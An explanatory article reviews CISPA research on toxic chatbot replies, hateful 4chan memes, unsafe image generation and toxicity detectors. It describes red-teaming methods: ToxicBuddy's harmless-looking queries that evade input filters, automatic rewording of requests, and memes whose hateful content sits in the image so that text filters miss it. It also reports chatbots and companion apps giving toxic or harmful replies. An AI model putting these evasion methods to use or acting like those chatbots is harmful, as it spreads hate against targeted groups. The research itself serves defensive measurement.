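# CISPA's research on toxic chatbots, hateful memes and automated content moderation

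## The research group, its measuring tools and the 2022 chatbot study

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is a publicly funded institute for computer security research in Saarbrücken, Germany. Its founding director, the computer scientist Michael Backes, traces the plan for the centre to December 2016, when the president of the Helmholtz Association, a large German research organisation, proposed a centre with base funding for more than 500 researchers. Since 2022, Backes and Yang Zhang, who leads a group at CISPA, have published a series of studies on AI and hateful content. Some studies measure how readily chatbots and image generators produce such content, and others measure how well automated tools detect it. Savvas Zannettou of TU Delft, in the Netherlands, is a frequent co-author. Yiting Qu, whose doctorate Backes and Zhang supervised, works on memes and unsafe images.

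To a security researcher, a chatbot is a system that accepts input from strangers, some of whom want it to misbehave. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), the chatbot study that opens the series, cites two precedents. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after it posted racist messages, and the South Korean chatbot Luda went offline in 2021 over hateful remarks. In such cases, security researchers routinely state what an attacker can see and do, build the attack, count how often it works, and then test defences against it.

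Much of the test material comes from 4chan, an anonymous internet forum divided into boards. Its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, covers politics and world events and is notorious for racism and antisemitism. It contains huge numbers of both hateful and harmless posts, and each can serve as a remark for a chatbot to answer. *Why So Toxic?* has seven authors, four of whom had helped compile a public archive of the board. The group's later meme studies also draw on /pol/.

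### From a score to a label

Reading a million posts by hand is impractical, so the researchers use a detector, a program that scores or labels text. Their detector is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective gives each passage a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and further scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Researchers then choose a threshold and classify everything at or above it as toxic. Si and colleagues chose 0.5, while other researchers use 0.7.

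Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or examine Perspective. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, they write that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not. A score therefore reflects the model's confidence under that artificial split, not the comment's severity or the share of readers who would object. They reject the usual explanation, quoted by a GitHub user, that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. The threshold is thus a convention, and moving it changes every percentage calculated from it.

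Four metrics describe how well a detector's labels match human judgement. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are toxic and a detector flags 12, 6 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic: 6 of 12, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags: 6 of 10, or 0.60.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of those two: 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55.
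- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the detector wrongly flags: 6 of 90, or about 7%.

This detector labels 90 of the 100 comments correctly, but so would a detector that never flagged anything. When toxic text is rare, a high rate of agreement is almost no evidence that a detector works, which matters for the 2022 study.

### What the chatbots answered

Si and colleagues took random samples of a million posts from each dataset, one from /pol/ and others from four Reddit forums (*funny*, *movies*, *politics* and *worldnews*). They kept posts of 5 to 20 words and sent each one, with no earlier conversation, to two freely available chatbots. BlenderBot-small has about 90 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers had tuned it on dialogues meant to teach empathy and general knowledge. TwitterBot has over 700 million, and its tuning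 data came from Twitter.

Perspective then scored every query and every reply, and the researchers sorted the pairs into four groups according to whether each half was toxic. For /pol/ posts and BlenderBot-small the result was:

- toxic query, toxic reply: 3.17% of all pairs
- toxic query, non-toxic reply: 24.98%
- non-toxic query, toxic reply: 5.21%
- non-toxic query, non-toxic reply: 66.64%

About 8.4% of replies were toxic, and most of those followed a query that Perspective had rated harmless. The study's non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 5.21%.

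Toxic queries were more likely than non-toxic ones to draw a toxic reply. Toxic queries made up 28.15% of the total (3.17 + 24.98), and about 11% of them (3.17 out of 28.15) drew a toxic reply. Non-toxic queries made up 71.85%, and about 7% of them (5.21 out of 71.85) did. Non-toxic queries still produced more toxic replies in total because there were two and a half times as many of them. A moderator can use the totals to work out how many toxic replies a filter on incoming messages would miss, but the rates are more useful for studying what leads the chatbot to give toxic replies.

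The same division for other rows of the study makes BlenderBot-small on /pol/ look like the exception:

| Posts from | Chatbot | Toxic query and reply, share of all pairs | Non-toxic query, toxic reply, share of all pairs | Toxic queries that drew a toxic reply | Non-toxic queries that drew a toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | BlenderBot-small | 3.17% | 5.21% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| /pol/ | TwitterBot | 4.30% | 2.68% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
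| Reddit *politics* | BlenderBot-small | 1.04% | 0.97% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| Reddit *politics* | TwitterBot | 2.09% | 1.46% | 13.1% | 1.7% |

Non-toxic queries account for more toxic replies than toxic queries only in the first row. On the other three Reddit forums, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate ranged from 0.45% to 1.20%. Some of the gap between platforms may come from the chatbots' training, since both chatbots had learned from the Reddit archive that supplied the Reddit queries.

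Many of the harmless queries that drew toxic replies concerned race, gender or politics, and questions drew such replies more often than statements did. Si and colleagues also took the /pol/ pairs with toxic replies and grouped the queries by meaning. The groups whose queries had the lowest average toxicity scores tended to have the highest reply scores. The researchers suggest that milder queries could bring out more toxic replies. But since every reply in these groups was already toxic, the pattern concerns how toxic such replies are, not how often they occur. The table shows that milder queries drew toxic replies less often.

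### ToxicBuddy and the defences

Sending a chatbot a million forum posts to find the few that draw toxic replies is slow, and the chatbot's operator would notice. So the researchers built ToxicBuddy, a small language model that writes harmless-looking test queries. It could help an attacker get toxic replies without triggering a filter on incoming messages, or help a developer audit a chatbot before release.

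The researchers first tested ToxicBuddy on the two chatbots they had already measured. On TwitterBot, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate rose from 2.68% with raw /pol/ posts to 23.47% with ToxicBuddy. On BlenderBot-small, with queries prepared for that chatbot, the rate fell from 5.21% to 2.70%, so the method did not always do better than replaying forum posts. The researchers ran a harder test on three chatbots that were not used to train ToxicBuddy: two larger BlenderBots and DialoGPT, a Microsoft model tuned on Reddit conversations.

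| Queries | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial queries written by people | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| ToxicBuddy, basic version | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, best version for each chatbot | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.70% |
| Highest ToxicBuddy rate with a safety filter in place | 0.50% | 1.23% | 3.83% |

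ToxicBuddy beat the human writers on all three, but the success measure favored it. A query-reply pair counts as a success only if the query scores as non-toxic, and the human-written queries were much more toxic, with an average score of 0.423 against ToxicBuddy's 0.223. Many of them could not count as successes whatever the chatbot replied. The average toxicity of replies was slightly higher for the human queries than for basic ToxicBuddy on both BlenderBots (0.152 against 0.142, and 0.206 against 0.180). ToxicBuddy still led everywhere on a second detector's count of unsafe replies. The safest conclusion is that ToxicBuddy was better at provoking chatbots with non-toxic queries, as it was designed to do, but not clearly better at provoking them overall.

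Si and colleagues then tried three defences.

The first was a safety filter, a separate classifier that replaces any utterance it judges unsafe with a marker. It worked best, as the last row of the table shows, though DialoGPT still gave toxic replies to nearly 4% of the most effective queries. The researchers say that the filter badly damages usefulness, because people who ask harmless questions get no proper answer. They give no measurement of this. The filter's false-positive rate on ordinary conversation would show whether they are right.

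The second defence, distillation, means training a small model to imitate a larger one. BlenderBot-medium is a distilled copy of BlenderBot-large, so this "defence" is a comparison between two columns of the table: 4.03% for the medium model against 10.57% for the large one, with the same version of ToxicBuddy. This time the researchers did check whether the defence made replies worse. They used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model (lower is better), and the small model scored 27.3 against 28.0 for the large one. Its replies were therefore no less fluent, although fluency is only part of being useful.

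For the third defence, the researchers tested a version of BlenderBot-large that its developers had tuned on about 10,000 conversations in which someone objects to an offensive remark and the conversation recovers. The basic attack's success rate fell from 6.67% to 2.77%, but the most successful version of the attack still reached 5.73%. The researchers report little loss of usefulness, but again give no figure.

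### How far the detector can be trusted

Every percentage so far depends on Perspective. To test it, three of the authors labelled 950 queries and replies by hand and took the majority vote as the correct label. They agreed fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Measured against their votes, Perspective had a precision of 0.53, meaning that nearly half the sentences it flagged were not toxic, and a recall of 0.64, meaning that it missed more than a third of the toxic ones. Its F1 score was 0.58. The printed disagreements include a mild remark about looking silly, which Perspective flagged, and an insulting generalization about Black people that contained no rude words, which it did not.

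The authors reply that Perspective is "accurate enough" for their purpose, citing mainly its agreement with other detectors. Its labels matched those of ToxicBert, an open model, on 96% of sentences, and those of a dialogue safety classifier on 79%.

That reply is weak. ToxicBert belongs to Detoxify, a family of open detectors whose training data, Hartmann and colleagues note, came from three public competitions that Jigsaw itself ran. Two detectors trained on the same notion of toxicity will make many of the same mistakes. ToxicBert's precision against the human labels was lower still, at 0.43. Most of the sentences were harmless, so high agreement was to be expected anyway.

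The paper's own numbers are a better defence of its totals, because Perspective's false alarms and misses partly cancel out. If Perspective flags 100 sentences, about 53 are toxic. Those 53 are 64% of all the toxic sentences, so the true total is about 83. If the same error rates held across the whole experiment, BlenderBot-small's share of toxic replies would fall from 8.4% to roughly 7%. This is a weaker defence of the non-toxic-to-toxic rate, which depends on correct labels for both the query and the reply, because a hateful query that Perspective misses is counted as non-toxic. Several of the paper's printed examples are such queries, loaded questions about Jews that scored below 0.5. Some of the replies counted as toxic, meanwhile, are no worse than calling a politician a terrible person.

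Si and colleagues set out to study offensive language "that involves hate or violent content", whereas Perspective is designed to detect rudeness that drives people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also over-flags African-American English and slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed, and it misses implicit hate. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

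Repeating the 2022 measurement is no longer simple, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without version numbers. When other researchers re-scored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. It will be impossible to repeat the measurement after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Jigsaw took no new requests for access after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million passages from 77 datasets as a fixed record for comparison, but these scores cannot be used to rate a new chatbot's replies.

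### Chatbots since 2022

*Why So Toxic?* appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbots it tested are now obsolete. The most direct comparison with a newer model is another CISPA paper, *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), by a team led by Boyang Zhang that included Shen, Backes and Yang Zhang. The team used Perspective to score 52,002 GPT-4 replies to everyday instructions. Thirteen replies, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5, and some of those answered an open request for an insult. In the 2022 study, the two larger BlenderBots had given toxic replies to about one in 140 polite-conversation queries. The prompts differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the drop is large. GPT-4 still wrote insults on request, but it refused when the researchers asked for insults against an identifiable group.

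More recent work has mostly replaced the toxicity score with a language model that judges whether a reply is harmful. The results depend heavily on the kind of product. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) put 5,000 risky questions to 16 services on which users chat with invented personas. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions were the hardest in an existing safety test, and toxic content was only one of the test's 16 categories, so neither figure describes ordinary use. In a result that recalls the 2022 finding, 7.7% of the character platforms' unsafe answers contained what the judging model considered toxic content although the question belonged to another category, compared with 3.2% for the general-purpose models.

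Companion apps can fail in a different way, by agreeing with users who say something dangerous or hateful. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine at-risk users, including people with eating disorders and a man with misogynistic "incel" beliefs. They judged 15.2% of 1,674 replies from the companion app Replika harmful, and 35.7% of 1,586 from Character.ai. Anger and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1% of Replika's replies. About nine in ten replies supported or echoed what the user had just said, even when that was harmful. Perspective, which detects rudeness, would pass many such replies.

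The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six leading assistants recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material in more than 25,000 chats (ADL, 2026). The news agency JNS reported the marks out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. A low mark can mean that an assistant argued for Holocaust denial when asked, which is a different failing from turning abusive unprompted.

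None of these studies measures how often a current assistant gives a toxic reply to a harmless remark, and their methods differ too much to yield one figure for chatbots in general. Models can also differ widely on the same test. On *CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety rather than toxicity, failure rates among seven recent models ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

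## Hateful memes, from 4chan to image generators, 2022–2026

Perspective analyzes only text, but much of the hateful material on /pol/ consists of memes, which are pictures, often with a caption, that people copy, alter and share. One of the most common is the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish man. Users constantly redraw it, adding a politician's hair, a national flag or a company's logo.

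Large platforms such as Facebook look for banned images by hashing. Software reduces each banned picture to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares every upload's hash with the stored ones. This catches near-identical copies, but a redrawn figure with a new hat and a flag behind it has a different hash and passes. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, call such pictures variants and propose a way to find them automatically.

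### Adding pictures together

They use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them online. One half of CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the other half does the same with a text. Training adjusts both halves so that an image and its text have similar embeddings, while mismatched pairs have dissimilar ones. A user can then search images by typing a description, or search texts by supplying an image.

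The slang of /pol/ is unusual, and an everyday phrase there may be the name of a meme, so Qu and colleagues trained CLIP further on the board's own posts. Their dataset holds 12.5 million image-text pairs from June 30, 2016 to July 31, 2017, of which they used 10.4 million for training and the rest for testing. The further training modestly improved CLIP's ability to find an image's original post among 10,000. When it returned between 50 and 500 candidates, its success rate rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

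The method depends on a property that researchers first noticed in embeddings of single words. Take the embedding of "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Qu and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings behave in a similar way. Real CLIP embeddings have 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a collection contains these pictures:

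- a known meme: (4, 0, 1)
- a photograph of a politician: (0, 4, 1)
- the meme redrawn with the politician's face: (2, 3, 1)
- a landscape: (0, 1, 4)

The average of the first two is (2, 2, 1). The method finds the picture closest to it using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). The redrawn meme's similarity to the average is (2×2 + 2×3 + 1×1) / (3 × 3.74), or 0.98. The known meme and the photograph each score 0.73, and the landscape scores 0.49, so the search returns the redrawn meme.

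Nothing here generates an image. The average is only a search query, and the result is always a picture that somebody had already posted.

Qu and colleagues also combined images with words. They added the embedding of the word "Nazi" to that of an image of Pepe the Frog, a cartoon frog popular on /pol/, and retrieved a frog with Nazi features. They gave the image a weight of 0.2 and the text 0.8 because, when they tried several weights on ten examples, the text made little difference below 0.8.

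They also tested whether the arithmetic depends on CLIP's training. They used four models to search for ten known variants, adding two images to find each one. Two versions of CLIP found ten and seven variants, while two models trained only on images found one and none. The score of ten is partly circular, because the same version of CLIP had been used to retrieve those variants originally. The other version was not used to retrieve them, and it still found far more than the image-only models.

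### Whom the memes attack

Before searching for variants, Qu and colleagues mapped the board's themes. They took a random sample of one million image-text pairs, added each image's embedding to that of its post, and used an algorithm to cluster nearby sums. The algorithm left 62% of the pairs unclustered. After dropping small clusters, the researchers had 1,229 left, covering only 9.4% of the posts, and they merged these by theme into 35 communities.

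Each community's hate score was the share of its posts that at least one of two text detectors flagged. The detectors were Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.7, and a commercial tool called Rewire. The researchers counted only attacks on people's identity as hate, because general abuse is so common on /pol/ that counting it would have labelled nearly everything hateful.

Antisemitism was the most prevalent theme. Communities about Jews or the Holocaust had the three highest scores, from 0.48 to 0.54, followed by communities about Africans (0.47), illegal immigration (0.45) and refugees in Europe (0.42). The five communities that the researchers call antisemitic contain about a fifth of the clustered posts.

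The score is a poor guide to the pictures because it is based only on the words posted with them. A hateful picture posted with a bland comment adds nothing to the score. A community labelled "White Supremacy" scored 0.19, lower than one about Australians, which scored 0.31.

### Finding the variants

For the case study, the researchers started from the Happy Merchant and searched the whole dataset in three steps.

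1. They kept every image whose cosine similarity to the original lay between 0.85 and 0.91. Below that window, most results were unrelated. Above it, they were mostly copies of the original.
2. For each of these variants, they looked for the picture that came closest to the variant when added to the original. They call this picture the influencer, meaning the presumed source of the new elements. They excluded near-copies of the variant, which would otherwise have won every time.
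3. They discarded any pair whose sum had a similarity to the variant below 0.94.

This left 3,321 pairs of variant and source. Three authors checked 100 pairs by hand and judged 78% of the variants and 53% of the sources correct. The share of correct sources rose to 61% when they accepted a correct source anywhere in the top ten results.

The paper's summary gives the number of variants as 3,300, but only 78% of these are real variants, so the true number is nearer 2,600, and many of those are visually identical. The most popular type showed the caricature behind a mask with a friendly face. Others combined it with Donald Trump, Pepe the Frog or Nazi symbols.

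For the text-guided search, the researchers used a language tool to extract the 30 most frequent names from the posts in each of four categories: people, places, groups (nationalities, religions and political groups) and organisations. They removed four unusable entries, then added each of the remaining 116 names to the caricature and searched for a matching variant. They found a real one for 75 names. The search succeeded more often for groups (80%) and places (77%) than for people (48%) and organisations (44%). A failure can mean either that the search missed a variant or that nobody had drawn one, so these percentages don't measure accuracy.

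Weekly post counts showed when each variant circulated. The Justin Trudeau variant appeared mainly in October 2016 and the Trump variant in April 2017, while the Hillary Clinton variant appeared throughout. A sudden rise in one variant could alert a platform to an organised campaign.

### Would it help a moderator?

The researchers had to set the similarity window by hand for each meme, which took one to two hours. For Pepe the Frog it was 0.93 to 0.95, which did not overlap with the window for the Happy Merchant. The search then found 6,357 pairs. In a check of 100, 94% of the variants were correct, but only 37% of the sources were. A correct variant of Pepe is not necessarily hateful. The Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols covers the racist versions of the frog, and a variant may not be one of them.

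All the data came from one forum and were more than five years old when the paper appeared. The authors assigned the labels themselves, and their three-way agreement on the Happy Merchant pairs was only 0.51. They also searched mostly the same posts they had used to train CLIP, although the purpose is to catch new images. This may matter little, since the model matched images to posts about equally well on pairs it was not trained on. More seriously, the paper leaves unknown how many variants the search missed, and how many of those it found a hash database would have caught anyway.

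The false matches followed a pattern. Some were pencil sketches in a similar style, but others were ordinary pictures of Jewish people. A platform that automatically removed every match would sometimes delete pictures of the people it meant to protect.

Qu and colleagues propose comparing each new upload with a platform's existing database of hateful symbols and having a human moderator review any matches, rather than removing them automatically. Only confirmed variants would enter the hash database, which would then block further copies automatically. Human review answers the objection about false matches, provided there are few enough of them for people to review.

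The 78% precision figure applies only to /pol/, because precision depends on how common the meme is. About 730 of the 3,321 matches were probably wrong, which works out to roughly 170 false matches and 600 correct ones per million images in the dataset. If a mainstream platform had a hundredth as many variants and the same rate of false matches, moderators would see 6 real variants among every 176 flagged images, a precision of about 3%. The rate of false matches might well be lower on a platform with fewer pictures of Hitler.

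### Unsafe Diffusion

While that paper was in preparation, image generators became freely available. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how often four open generators produced unsafe images. They counted sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe, so a picture of a politician could count.

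| Prompts | Number | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | Open copy of DALL·E 2 | DALL·E mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts from 4chan | 500 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| Users' prompts, found with unsafe keywords | 404 | 39.3% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompts written by the researchers to be unsafe | 30 | 68.9% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Harmless photo captions | 500 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
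| All | 1,434 | 18.9% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 16.6% |

The overall figure of 14.56% depends on the mix of prompts. It was 0.5% for the harmless captions alone and would be about 22% without them.

The paper calls unsafe training images the root cause. It estimates that 3.5% to 5.8% of the generators' training images were unsafe, and that most of the unsafe ones were political. But its comparison of four models gives this explanation little support. DALL·E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images, 0.06%, and generated the largest share of hateful pictures, 2.7%. Four models are too few to settle whether the explanation is right. A model trained without any hateful symbols would presumably be bad at drawing them, but differences in the amount of hateful training data do not explain why some generators produced more hateful pictures than others.

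Of 20 memes popular on /pol/, DALL·E mini could draw four from their names, including Pepe the Frog, and the other three models could draw none. The researchers then tried to reproduce the targets of 150 real variants from the earlier study, using three image-editing methods that start from existing pictures of a meme. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 300 results, counting an image as a success if it kept the meme's features and clearly showed the target. The best method succeeded 24% of the time, and the other two 9% and 10%.

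Qu and colleagues describe the generated variants as comparable to real ones. This is fair for similarity to the original meme, which averaged 0.79 for real variants and between 0.71 and 0.78 for generated ones. It is less fair for similarity to the target, which was 0.22 for real variants and 0.16 to 0.18 for generated ones. Even the best method failed in three of every four attempts, but an abuser can discard the failures, and the method needed only about 15 minutes of preparation on a powerful machine.

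The researchers also built a filter for unsafe images. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter measures how close an image is to a list of unsafe concepts and replaces it with a black field if it is too close (Koltermann 2023, *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, a CISPA news item). The new filter instead places five small classifiers on top of CLIP, one for each kind of unsafe image. On hand-labelled images, it reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for the built-in filter. The built-in filter's accuracy was 75%, hardly better than the score of about 73% that calling every image safe would have achieved.

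The new filter was weak at detecting hateful memes, flagging only 44% of the successful variants (19 of 43). This is probably because only 35 of the 800 labelled images were hateful, and only some of those were available for training.

The other two remedies were to clean the training data and to block prompts that contain unsafe words. Blocking 66 keywords cut the share of unsafe images from 14.56% to 9.34%. The test favored the blocklist, since the researchers had used the same 66 words to find one of their prompt sets.

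### When a generator understands the prompt

In the 2023 results, the copy of DALL·E 2 produced the fewest unsafe images, but its images also matched the harmful prompts least well. Its lower rate may be due more to following prompts poorly than to any safety measure.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026) examined this problem in newer generators. It compared two recent versions of Stable Diffusion with five open multimodal models, which handle language and image generation in one system. With external safety filters off, each model produced ten images for each of 1,184 prompts, 82,880 images in all. Most of the prompts came from *Unsafe Diffusion*. OpenAI's moderation tool classified the images. On a sample of 400, it agreed with human labels 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the 2023 CISPA filter.

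The multimodal models produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the two diffusion models averaged 28% and 20% unsafe images, while the multimodal models ranged from 30% to 61%. When the researchers translated these prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models' rate fell to zero because they could not follow the instructions. One multimodal model, VILA-U, still produced unsafe images 24% of the time.

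Leng and colleagues then gave the models 50 complicated prompts from 4chan and counted damaged images, which were either garbled or only displayed the prompt's words. Damaged images made up 80% and 66% of the diffusion models' output, and at most 4.5% of the multimodal models' output. Harmless rewrites of the same prompts gave nearly the same rates, so offensive words were not the cause. The moderation tool rated 99.4% of the damaged images from the unsafe prompts as safe.

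Damaged images could have lowered the diffusion models' measured rates of unsafe images. In a further run with an added filter, 2.7% of the larger diffusion model's images for 4chan prompts were still unsafe, compared with 10% to 37% for the multimodal models. If four in five of its images were damaged, the rate among the intact ones was about 13.5%, which is within the multimodal range. The same rough correction raises the faster diffusion model's rate only to about 4%. The correction is probably too large, because the researchers picked the 50 prompts for their complexity and the full set probably has a smaller share of damaged images.

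The gap between the two types is also less consistent than the paper suggests. When the researchers used the 2023 CISPA filter to judge the images, the diffusion model FLUX.1-schnell scored 49% on the short prompts written to be unsafe, above two of the five multimodal models. DALL·E 2, which OpenAI offers only as an online service with its own filters, scored 4%. Those filters rejected many requests, so the main results measure open models without protection and are a poor guide to commercial services.

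### Models that read memes

A model that understands images could also help moderators by explaining unfamiliar memes. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested seven open vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They used 34 well-known hateful memes from the Anti-Defamation League's database and five new ones. Three authors rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how informative and how sound they were.

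When the models weren't told a meme's name, the best one averaged 3.87 for informativeness and 4.07 for soundness, and the weakest averaged 3.09 and 3.68. Providing the name helped most with obscure symbols. One meme refers to the bowl haircut of the white supremacist murderer Dylann Roof, and a model mistook it for a white onion. Giving one model the name raised the soundness of its answers about this meme from 3.14 to 4.16. The models scored somewhat lower on the five new memes than on the old ones.

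The questions may have made the models look more capable than they are. Four in five were specific to a meme, and some gave away the answer, such as one asking which community the picture negatively stereotypes. A moderator who doesn't recognize an image couldn't ask that. When the models had to judge the tone themselves, they sometimes described the Happy Merchant as playful.

Ma and colleagues next asked four of the models to write hate speech, jokes and slogans based on the memes. About 40% of the hate speech from the smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, scored above 0.7 for toxicity on Perspective, but only about 20% scored above 0.7 for identity attack, which is closer to what most people mean by hate. The 13-billion-parameter versions rarely passed either threshold and often explained why the request was harmful. Automatically rewording the request raised the share of toxic replies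 from one small model to above 60%.

For jokes and slogans, the share above the thresholds was close to 10%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. No model refused any of these requests. All the hateful content was in the picture and the wording was innocent, so a filter that checks only the text of a request would have missed it.

These models date from 2023, and 39 memes is a small sample. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) introduced a much larger test of 50,430 pairings between real memes and harmful or harmless instructions, including longer conversations. Ma and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V because these usually refused to answer questions about hateful memes. Refusing prevents the abuse they measured but also makes the models useless to a moderator who needs to know what a symbol means.

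## Detecting and rewriting toxic text with language models, 2023–2026

A platform that moderates text with a ready-made detector such as Perspective also adopts that detector's definition of toxicity. Definitions also vary between researchers' datasets. One collection of tweets from the 2020 US election concerns hate against politicians, while another covers offensive posts from Reddit, Twitter and fringe sites such as Stormfront. A detector trained on one collection learns the annotators' habits and the collection's typical vocabulary, which may not apply to other text.

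Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, measured the damage. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. It scored at least 0.80 on unseen comments from the same collection, but only 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of sentences that researchers wrote to test hate detectors. (The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.)

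A platform that retrains its detector on thousands of newly labelled texts would have to do so again whenever its rules or its users' slang changed. He, Zannettou and colleagues tested a less demanding method, prompt tuning, in *You Only Prompt Once*, a CISPA-led paper from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### How prompt tuning works

The simplest way to detect toxic text with a language model is to give it an instruction. He and colleagues gave the model a text and asked whether the text contained "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". This needs no training, but the result depends on the instruction's wording and on how well the model follows instructions. Fine-tuning retrains the whole model on labelled examples and produces a new copy for every task.

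Prompt tuning trains a prompt without changing the model itself. A language model converts each word or word fragment into an embedding before processing it. Prompt tuning places a few extra embeddings before those of the text and adjusts them until the model gives the right answers. The extra embeddings act as an instruction, but nobody can read them because they don't correspond to real words.

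Training repeats three steps:

1. The model reads the extra embeddings and a labelled text, and assigns probabilities to the answers "Yes" (toxic) and "No".
2. A loss function measures the error. If the text is toxic and "Yes" gets a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. At a probability of 0.7 it would be 0.36.
3. The training program works out which small changes to the extra embeddings would reduce the loss, and makes them.

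In the paper's notation, the aim is to find

φ* = arg min_φ L(f(X, φ, θ), Y)

Here X is the set of texts, Y their labels, f the model's prediction and L the loss. Training changes only φ, the numbers that make up the prompt, and keeps the model's own parameters, θ, frozen. Fine-tuning would minimise the same loss by changing θ.

He and his colleagues tuned prompts for two versions of GPT-2 and three of T5, an older Google model. All five have fewer than a billion parameters. For classification, they ran 2,000 steps with 32 texts per step.

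### Classifying texts

The researchers used five datasets: the election tweets, HateCheck, HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab), SBIC (the collection that includes Stormfront) and MHS (the comments on which DistilBERT scored 0.80). They balanced each one so that half its texts were toxic. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Perspective, threshold 0.5 | Perspective, best threshold | T5-base, tuned prompt | T5-large, written prompt |
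|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| Election tweets | 0.506 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.632 |
| HateCheck | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.841 | 0.569 |
| SBIC | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.619 |
| MHS | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.664 |
| Average | 0.690 | 0.768 | 0.805 | 0.630 |

Written prompts did even worse than they appear to in the last column, because a detector that flags every text has an F1 score of 0.667 when half the texts are toxic. T5-large flagged nearly every text in HateXplain, and its accuracy over all five datasets was 54%, barely better than guessing. With the same written prompt, the other four models had average F1 scores below 0.17.

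The tuned prompts clearly beat the written ones, but the comparison with Perspective is less fair because He and colleagues tuned each prompt on the dataset they then tested it on, and used Perspective off the shelf. In an appendix, they report that using the best threshold for each dataset raises Perspective's average to 0.768, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. On the election tweets, for example, Perspective missed nearly two-thirds of the toxic ones at a threshold of 0.5, and the best threshold was 0.23. On MHS, Perspective beat every tuned prompt even at 0.5.

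The HateCheck scores probably also overstate how well prompt tuning works. HateCheck's sentences come from templates, and He and colleagues split them at random into training and test sets, so the training set probably contained near-copies of the test sentences.

Using T5-base, He and colleagues tuned prompts on one dataset and tested them on another, in all 20 combinations. This is a fairer test of general ability, because neither the prompt nor Perspective has adapted to the new labels. F1 scores averaged 0.55 and fell below 0.5 in seven combinations. Only the prompt tuned on MHS and tested on the election tweets beat Perspective at its default threshold. So what the prompts learned was mostly specific to each dataset.

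The authors reply that a few new labels fix this. With 500 training examples per dataset, T5-base averaged 0.760 on four datasets (they left out the election tweets, which had only 586 examples in total). That is a good result for a day or two of labelling, but Perspective with its best thresholds averages 0.769 on the same four, and a platform could use its 500 labels to choose a threshold instead. Prompt tuning makes most sense where a platform's rules differ from Perspective's in more than strictness, because changing the threshold doesn't change what a detector measures.

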